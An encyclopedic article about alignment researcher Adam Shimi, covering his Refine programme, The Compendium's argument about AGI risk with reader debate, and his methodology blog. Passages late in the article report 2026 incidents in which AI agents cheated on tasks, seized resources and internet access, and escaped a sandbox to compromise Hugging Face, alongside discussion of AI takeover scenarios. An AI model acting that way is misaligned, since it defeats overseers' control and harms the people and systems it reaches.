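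Shimi thought the alignment field was failing to produce researchers with new approaches. Most training relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers absorbed their mentors' view of the problem. His main example was SERI MATS (now MATS), a programme in which participants work under such mentors. He called this the "accelerated PhD" model. It suited people who wanted to advance an existing line of research, but he thought it made a very different one harder to imagine. Other potential researchers never started because they believed they had to read all the earlier literature or master advanced mathematics, philosophy or machine learning. Those who started alone got almost no feedback.

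Shimi concluded that a programme should look for people with unusual ideas and help them develop their own research agendas. Shimi thought their mentor should be a generalist who could see the strengths and faults of almost any approach without steering participants towards a favourite. Shimi was the only mentor for the first cohort.

### Twelve weeks in France and London

Refine ran from August to October 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had earlier supported Shimi's research, paid for it. Participants received travel, housing and a stipend advertised at about $3,000 a month after tax. For administrative reasons, the programme began in France before moving to Conjecture's London offices.

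Shimi chose five participants: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Above all, he wanted people who were "relentlessly resourceful", a quality the investor Paul Graham looks for in startup founders. He ranked access to strange ideas next and knowledge of alignment last.

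The first two weeks covered the philosophy of science and the epistemology of alignment. In the other ten, each participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, useful parts and limits with Shimi. The participant then pursued any new questions the discussion had opened up or, if there were none, wrote up the idea and moved on to another. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, Kosoy and Hubinger, agreed to assess the work of at least some participants at the end.

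Shimi called Refine an experiment. If it produced exciting research and researchers, Conjecture would prioritise repeating and expanding it. If not, the company would learn what it could and try something else. Shimi worried that constant judgement would harm the participants, so he planned to evaluate them only during selection and after the programme ended.

### Zero out of five

Shimi published his assessment of Refine on 24 November 2022 in *What I Learned Running Refine*. The goal had been to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and by that measure he scored the programme 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working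 on alignment directly. He did not say which description applied to which participant.

By other measures the programme went well. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and Shimi found some of them exciting. The forum's *Refine* page includes Bricman's proposal for linking an AI's internal representations to human ones and Chin's newcomer's guide to technical AI safety. In an exit survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants now understood the problem deeply. He added in a footnote that some feedback had been negative and that some participants had already been working in the field. Leahy and his colleagues concluded that Refine had done more to bring people into the field than to produce research.

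Shimi blamed three failures, one of which was his choice of where to advertise. He used websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), and these drew similar people. He thought these channels could never have brought in a linguist or a sociologist.

Selection was also an issue. To do independent conceptual research straight after such a programme, a person has to want to start immediately, tolerate the emotional and financial strain, generate ideas and learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these points, but each needed to improve on at least one.

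Shimi also criticized the content of Refine. The group had mostly discussed unbounded atomic optimization and epistemological vigilance and given feedback on ideas. He now thought participants should have begun with a quick tour of existing research, structured exercises and a serious attempt to find holes in models of alignment. Refine was supposed to protect newcomers from other people's view of the problem, but its teaching centred on two of Shimi's own ideas, and a tour of existing research would introduce them to the established views too.

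Shimi had also come to doubt Refine's goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what to do about alignment, to the next generation. He thought this made sense if there was plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he expected AGI soon, and he believed his epistemology team had a promising plan that nobody else was pursuing. He also considered himself worse at building the field than almost everyone he knew who did it. Conjecture therefore planned no second cohort.

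### Five people and no comparison group

A score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence about whether a programme like Refine can work. If each participant had a one-in-five chance of forming a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the chance were one in ten, this would happen 59% of the time. Shimi hoped to find more researchers like Wentworth, Kosoy and Paul Christiano, who are rare, so even one success in ten would have been a good result. The score mainly rules out very high success rates, since even at 45% only about one cohort in twenty would produce no successes.

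The result also supports only limited conclusions, because Shimi assessed the participants within weeks of the programme's end and a new research agenda can take years to form. He had made a similar point in July, when he quoted a passage by the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb about people whose work shows no results for years and then suddenly succeeds.

Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell what Refine changed. The participants said that it had helped them more than their alternatives would have, but there were only five of them, and the survey came from the programme that had paid and housed them. When a reader asked whether MATS or similar programmes had statistics on how many conceptual researchers they produced, Shimi knew of none, so it is unclear whether Refine did better or worse than they did.

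His three explanations are plausible, but the pilot could not test them because all five participants went through the same recruitment and teaching. It also could not test his claim about mentors. The participants had no specialist mentor and still produced nothing radically different, which might mean that mentors were never the main obstacle. But Shimi had recruited from communities that already shared many ideas about alignment, which could also explain the result. His decision to stop is better supported, since it depended mostly on what else he could do with his time and on the growth of other programmes.

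### Outside criticism

In 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on a forum for effective altruists. They rated most of its public research low in quality and said its posts often left their assumptions and evidence unclear. Their detailed examples came from other parts of the company, such as its work on language models and interpretability. On Refine they relied on Shimi's retrospective and noted only that the programme seemed to have missed its goals. Shimi had tried to make the field's assumptions explicit, so the complaint about assumptions fits his work poorly. The complaint about evidence fits better, because the epistemology team had not shown that its ideas improved anyone's research.

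Conjecture called the assessment a "hit piece" that contained inaccuracies and criticized strategies the company had already abandoned. However, it agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had said so publicly. One reader defended the company's approach, arguing that a group that makes many risky bets should expect most to fail, so early output is a poor way to judge it. The critics asked how else anyone could evaluate such a group, especially one with $10 million and about twenty staff. Refine was also a search for rare successes, but a much smaller and cheaper one.

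In a 2023 discussion of the MATS curriculum, another critic quoted Shimi's call for far more conceptual approaches and disagreed. The critic argued that, with limited resources and little time, the best number was probably five to seven or even fewer, because a handful of sound approaches used together would cover almost everything that matters. A MATS organiser replied that the programme did not aim to maximise originality either. The organiser thought good original research came from combining broad knowledge, deep technical knowledge and careful thought about methods, and said MATS tried to teach all three.

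The organiser disagreed with Shimi less than the commenter did, and thought there was some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms. MATS had already run workshops on research strategy and was planning others on originality. Shimi had shared some of his ideas about method with the organisers and expected MATS to use them. He thought the main part of Refine that MATS would not replace was its attempt to reach people with very different backgrounds, which Refine had not managed to do.

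## The Compendium, writing on methodology and later work

Shimi wrote *The Compendium* with Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti for readers who knew nothing about alignment. On the front page, they warn that companies are racing to build AI smarter than humans although "no one knows how to keep control of these AIs".

In the Future of Life Institute's November 2024 podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Leahy said that the idea for The Compendium was his, but that the writing was "very much a team project" to which he had probably not contributed the most. All five authors signed the whole document, and no published breakdown shows who wrote which chapters, so Shimi's share of the text is unknown. Shimi did answer readers' comments and promise corrections. Another author told readers that the five held different views on governance,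 so some of what the document says on that subject may not be Shimi's opinion.

The authors wanted to collect arguments scattered across blog posts and interviews and present them without jargon. Leahy also wanted to criticize organizations that others were reluctant to criticize. He told the Future of Life Institute that policymakers in Washington kept meeting people who said AI might kill everyone but then opposed a ban. Leahy thought some of these people wanted to stop AGI and others wanted to build it themselves, and that they should argue about this openly.

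### The argument

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues set out most of the steps below in a summary for an effective altruism forum. The description of AI as "grown" comes from the podcast.

1. Developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than write them line by line. Progress depends mainly on resources such as computing power, and much less on new insights.
2. Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence that could show where this progress will stop. People have to go by what they observe, which is that AI capabilities are rising very fast.
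3. An AI that can do everything a person can do on a computer can also do AI research. It will soon improve itself to superintelligence, and then to a level that the authors compare to a god.
4. Nobody can control AI that much smarter than humans. It could wipe out humanity without malice, as humans have wiped out other species while pursuing their own ends.
5. Living safely with such systems would take breakthroughs worthy of Nobel prizes, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that have resisted science. There is probably not enough time.
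6. Technical safety research is not on track to solve the problem, and present governance cannot stop the race. The companies in the race have co-opted many of these efforts.
7. The companies keep going because they believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain extreme power. Governments will soon support them.
8. People therefore have to oppose the race and build global institutions that can govern the technology, starting with civic action by ordinary citizens.

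The Compendium sorts those who want AGI into five groups. Utopists believe they can use it to create a wonderful future, and Leahy put Anthropic and many people at OpenAI in this group. Big technology companies want power and now supply most of the money. Accelerationists think new technology is always good, zealots would welcome AI replacing humanity, and opportunists go wherever there is money. Leahy argued that profit alone could not explain the race to AGI, because the race had made little business sense before the recent excitement about AI.

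Much of the urgency comes from the speed of self-improvement. The authors thought an AI about as capable as all of humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months. One reader agreed that such a jump was possible but noticed that the authors mostly assumed it. If the jump took decades, step 5 would be much weaker, because people would have time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrived.

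### Objections and replies

Some readers thought the proposed actions were too modest. One pointed out that The Compendium called its subject the most important issue in the world and then advised people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends, and asked why anyone would leave a good job in AI safety for that. They wanted more ambitious examples, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI researchers who had turned to warning the public and advising governments.

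One author replied that they had cut a section on how the small steps add up to preventing extinction because they could not explain it well enough before the release. They had written the list for newcomers, hoped experienced people would contact them directly, and planned to put bigger projects in a second version. The author was conceding a real gap, since the first version went from individual action to global governance with little in between. The work of Miotti's organization, ControlAI, is one example of what could fill it. According to its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and brought together over 110 British lawmakers who recognize superintelligence as a national security threat.

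Another reader denied that a powerful AI would have to turn on its operators. They argued that most countries don't have constant coups, even though an army could overthrow almost any civilian government and nobody can read or edit a general's mind. They also suggested that people might be able to control AI as a small driver controls an enormous dump truck, especially since existing systems already understand subtle instructions.

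Another reader answered that generals in a country like the United States can't simply order a coup, because their subordinates would report them. On this view, armies stay loyal partly because plotting takes many people, a constraint that would not apply to a single AI able to act alone. The Compendium argues that an AI needs no hostility to be dangerous, only power, autonomy and goals that differ from those of its operators. But this doesn't explain why the goals would differ so much, which is the point in dispute. Several readers said the document never properly explained why systems that mostly behave well today should become catastrophic as they grow stronger. Shimi, writing as adamShimi, accepted the criticism and said the authors had heard it from several people, far more often from very technical readers than from others, and were working on better arguments.

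The Compendium also uses chess to show how decisive a gap in ability can be. It gives an average player rated 1,200 one chance in a million against a grandmaster rated 2,500, and essentially none against the best program, rated 3,600. The standard rating formula gives the weaker player a higher expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(1300/400)), or about 1 in 1,800, against the grandmaster, and about one in a million against the program. A reader raised a deeper problem: chess is perfectly predictable but the world is chaotic, so even an extremely intelligent AI could not foresee everything. This limits how well anyone can plan, but it doesn't put humans on equal terms with the AI.

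The exchange about generals led a reader to object that many AIs would face the same coordination problems as human plotters. A billion copies of some future GPT would have to organize, avoid detection and hold on to power afterwards. The reader did expect AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but gradually and lawfully.

The replies came from other readers, not the authors. They argued that human plotters cannot copy themselves, whereas a developer can run millions of copies of one model with nearly identical values and retrain them all together. AIs could also live in peace under strict laws of their own and still have no reason to respect human rights, unless some of them cared about humans. One reader added that people now gain more from trading with others than from robbing them, and that this would change once machines did all the work more cheaply.

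Events have since weakened the objection. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary review of the book of the same name, describes groups of AI agents that broke loose within OpenAI. Over the summer of 2026, the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, and they debated with one another and chose leaders. The reviewers have long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone and are hardly neutral, but the episode makes coordination between AI agents much less hypothetical. However, these groups were short-lived and had to start again several times, so they had not managed the hardest part of a coup, staying in power.

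### Hedging and the prologue

Readers also objected to the tone. One thought the introduction should admit early on how crazy it sounds that an AI would kill everybody, since most people find the idea bizarre. One of the authors, apparently Shimi, replied that such hedging makes writers sound more uncertain and defensive than they want to be. The authors preferred not to be defensive about claims they thought the evidence supported. But the reader had only asked them to acknowledge the audience's disbelief before answering it, not to weaken the claim.

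Another reader disliked the prologue's references to machines of "hateful competition" and to evil triumphing when good people do nothing. The reader argued that indifference would be enough to cause extinction, and that talk of evil could suggest that AI developers meant to do harm. Shimi answered that the adversarial tone was "an explicit choice", in contrast to the rest of the document. He was waiting for more feedback to see whether it put people off.

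### The electricity of 1,000 households

The Compendium named power as the most likely near-term limit on AI and compared the electricity that data centres use for training to the yearly consumption of up to 1,000 average US households. A reader checked this figure and found it far too low. An average household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, or a continuous 1.23 kilowatts. xAI's Memphis cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips drew about 150 megawatts, as much as roughly 120,000 households. Even the 16,000-chip cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3 405B drew about 24 megawatts, as much as 19,000 households.

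The comparison works better for the total energy a training run consumes. The reader assumed that each chip draws 1,500 watts, including the surrounding equipment, and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which comes to 3.75 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. Llama's training needed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it consumed 1.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 41 million kilowatt-hours, the annual use of 3,800 households. GPT-4's training took half as many operations, and the calculation for it counted only the chips' own consumption, so the result was 900 or 1,700 households, depending on the type of chip.

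A figure of 1,000 is therefore reasonable for the chips that trained GPT-4, but it doesn't measure the limit the authors were discussing. A power station or grid connection restricts how much electricity a data centre can draw at any moment. By that measure, the large clusters equalled tens of thousands of households or more, so the authors understated their point.

Shimi replied that they wanted to check the maths and would update both the numbers and the reasoning if the reader was right. In his comments, he mentions no later correction of this passage, but he does mention others to The Compendium, which the authors call a "living document". One patch fixed a typo and a misleading footnote on the falling cost of training. The footnote had compared $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 with $20 for a much smaller version in 2024, a 2,150-fold fall. A reader pointed out that training the full-sized model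 now cost about $250, which makes the fall about 170-fold.

### The argument after the summer of 2026

The Compendium's claim about control has gained the most support of its main claims. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These organizations have some of the best safety expertise, so their failures are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain even current systems. The failures are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because it might be harder to control for other reasons, or developers might build it only after learning from such incidents.

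The authors had also denied that a "warning shot", an AI accident short of catastrophe, would bring governments together. One reader doubted that anyone was relying on this, since AI companies had already talked with the US government many times without an accident. In September 2026, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urged governments to prohibit superintelligence instead of waiting for "another warning shot". That wording implies that at least one had already come without producing a ban. But the incidents were only weeks old, and governments rarely agree on anything that quickly.

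A critic of the 2024 release predicted that The Compendium would not reach a large audience, because most people did not find arguments about alignment compelling, however well written. That reason now looks weak. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people discovered in September 2026 that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, and that many panicked. But the trigger was a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, so the critic may still have been right about The Compendium's reach.

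### For Methods

Shimi also writes a blog called For Methods, which covers alignment along with many other subjects, including cooking, history and self-help. Its title is a reply to *Against Method*, a 1975 book by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. In *A Methodologist's Apology*, where "apology" means a defence, Shimi describes methodology as the study of all the ways people solve problems. He is as interested in how animators make a drawing seem alive as in how engineers build bridges. He wants to know how successful methods work, why people still fail at some important problems, and why the successful methods don't solve those problems too. He counts nutrition and AI alignment among the failures, and thinks alignment "has made next to no progress in ten years".

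Shimi had argued since 2021 that alignment researchers should draw on many ways of producing knowledge. On the blog, he extends this to every skilled activity and focuses on the techniques themselves, using theories of knowledge to explain them. He rejects any single scientific method, such as trying to refute hypotheses, as Popper recommended, or updating probabilities by Bayes' rule, because such ideals leave out the small details that make real techniques succeed or fail.

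Feyerabend had used the history of science to make much the same case, and Shimi agrees with that part. But Feyerabend also wrote that the only principle defensible in all circumstances was "anything goes". Shimi thinks this doesn't follow, because methods can vary enormously and still work for reasons that a general theory could explain. Feyerabend later said that "anything goes" was only what a believer in universal rules would have to conclude from the history, not a principle of his own. Even on this reading the two disagree, because Shimi expects to find a pattern in the history.

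Shimi found a candidate for the pattern in *Physics Avoidance* (2017), by the philosopher Mark Wilson. Most problems involve far too many variables for a brain or even a supercomputer to solve by brute calculation, so Wilson asks how people solve any of them. Shimi summarizes the answer as "We cheat". People find shortcuts, which work only where the world has a convenient property that Shimi calls a regularity. For example, cooks can make a good stew without scales because the exact proportions hardly matter, but the same approach produces a bad cake because proportions matter in baking.

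Regularities also help explain his earlier view that physicists' methods don't necessarily work in other fields. He says physicists almost always fail at complex problems in social science, medicine or AI alignment, despite their intelligence and powerful theories. In physics, many processes follow well-behaved mathematical functions, so a good guess often gets close to the answer. Societies and diseases may lack that regularity, in which case physicists' best tools don't work.

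"Almost always" is too strong without a count, and there are famous exceptions, such as Francis Crick, who trained as a physicist and then helped discover the structure of DNA. Crick's success still fits the explanation quite well, because the discovery relied on X-ray diffraction, which works when molecules are arranged in a repeating pattern. The greater problem is that the theory risks being circular, since anyone can say after a failure that the necessary regularity was missing. To predict failures, a researcher would have to identify the regularity a method needs and check for it before trying the method somewhere new. Shimi admits that he is far from a theory that can do this for any method.

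He hopes such a theory would replace what the software engineer Jimmy Koppel calls "citrus advice". In the 18th century the British navy learned that lemon juice prevents scurvy, but nobody knew why. Sailors later switched to limes, and polar explorers were still getting scurvy in 1910. Advice to eat citrus needs a long list of exceptions, such as not to boil the juice or store it in copper. Those exceptions are unnecessary if the advice is to get vitamin C, which is what prevents scurvy.

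Shimi's first large case was the family trees that biologists draw for species and linguists for languages. Scholars of old manuscripts use the same method. If two copies of a text share an unusual mistake, the scribes probably worked from a common source that already contained it. The method depends on copyists passing on most of the errors they inherit and seldom making the same new one independently. It works less well when a scribe compares several copies, just as borrowed words complicate the family tree of a language.

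### Roles and collaborators since 2024

Few sources cover Shimi's work after The Compendium. A podcast episode about the document, *The Compendium* (2025), featured Leahy and Alfour as guests in March 2025. Miotti is the only one of Shimi's four co-authors whom a later source clearly places alongside him. ControlAI's undated team page lists Miotti as founder and chief executive, and Shimi and Tolga Bilge as its two policy researchers. No dated source from 2025 or 2026 describes Shimi's work at ControlAI or confirms that he stayed there.
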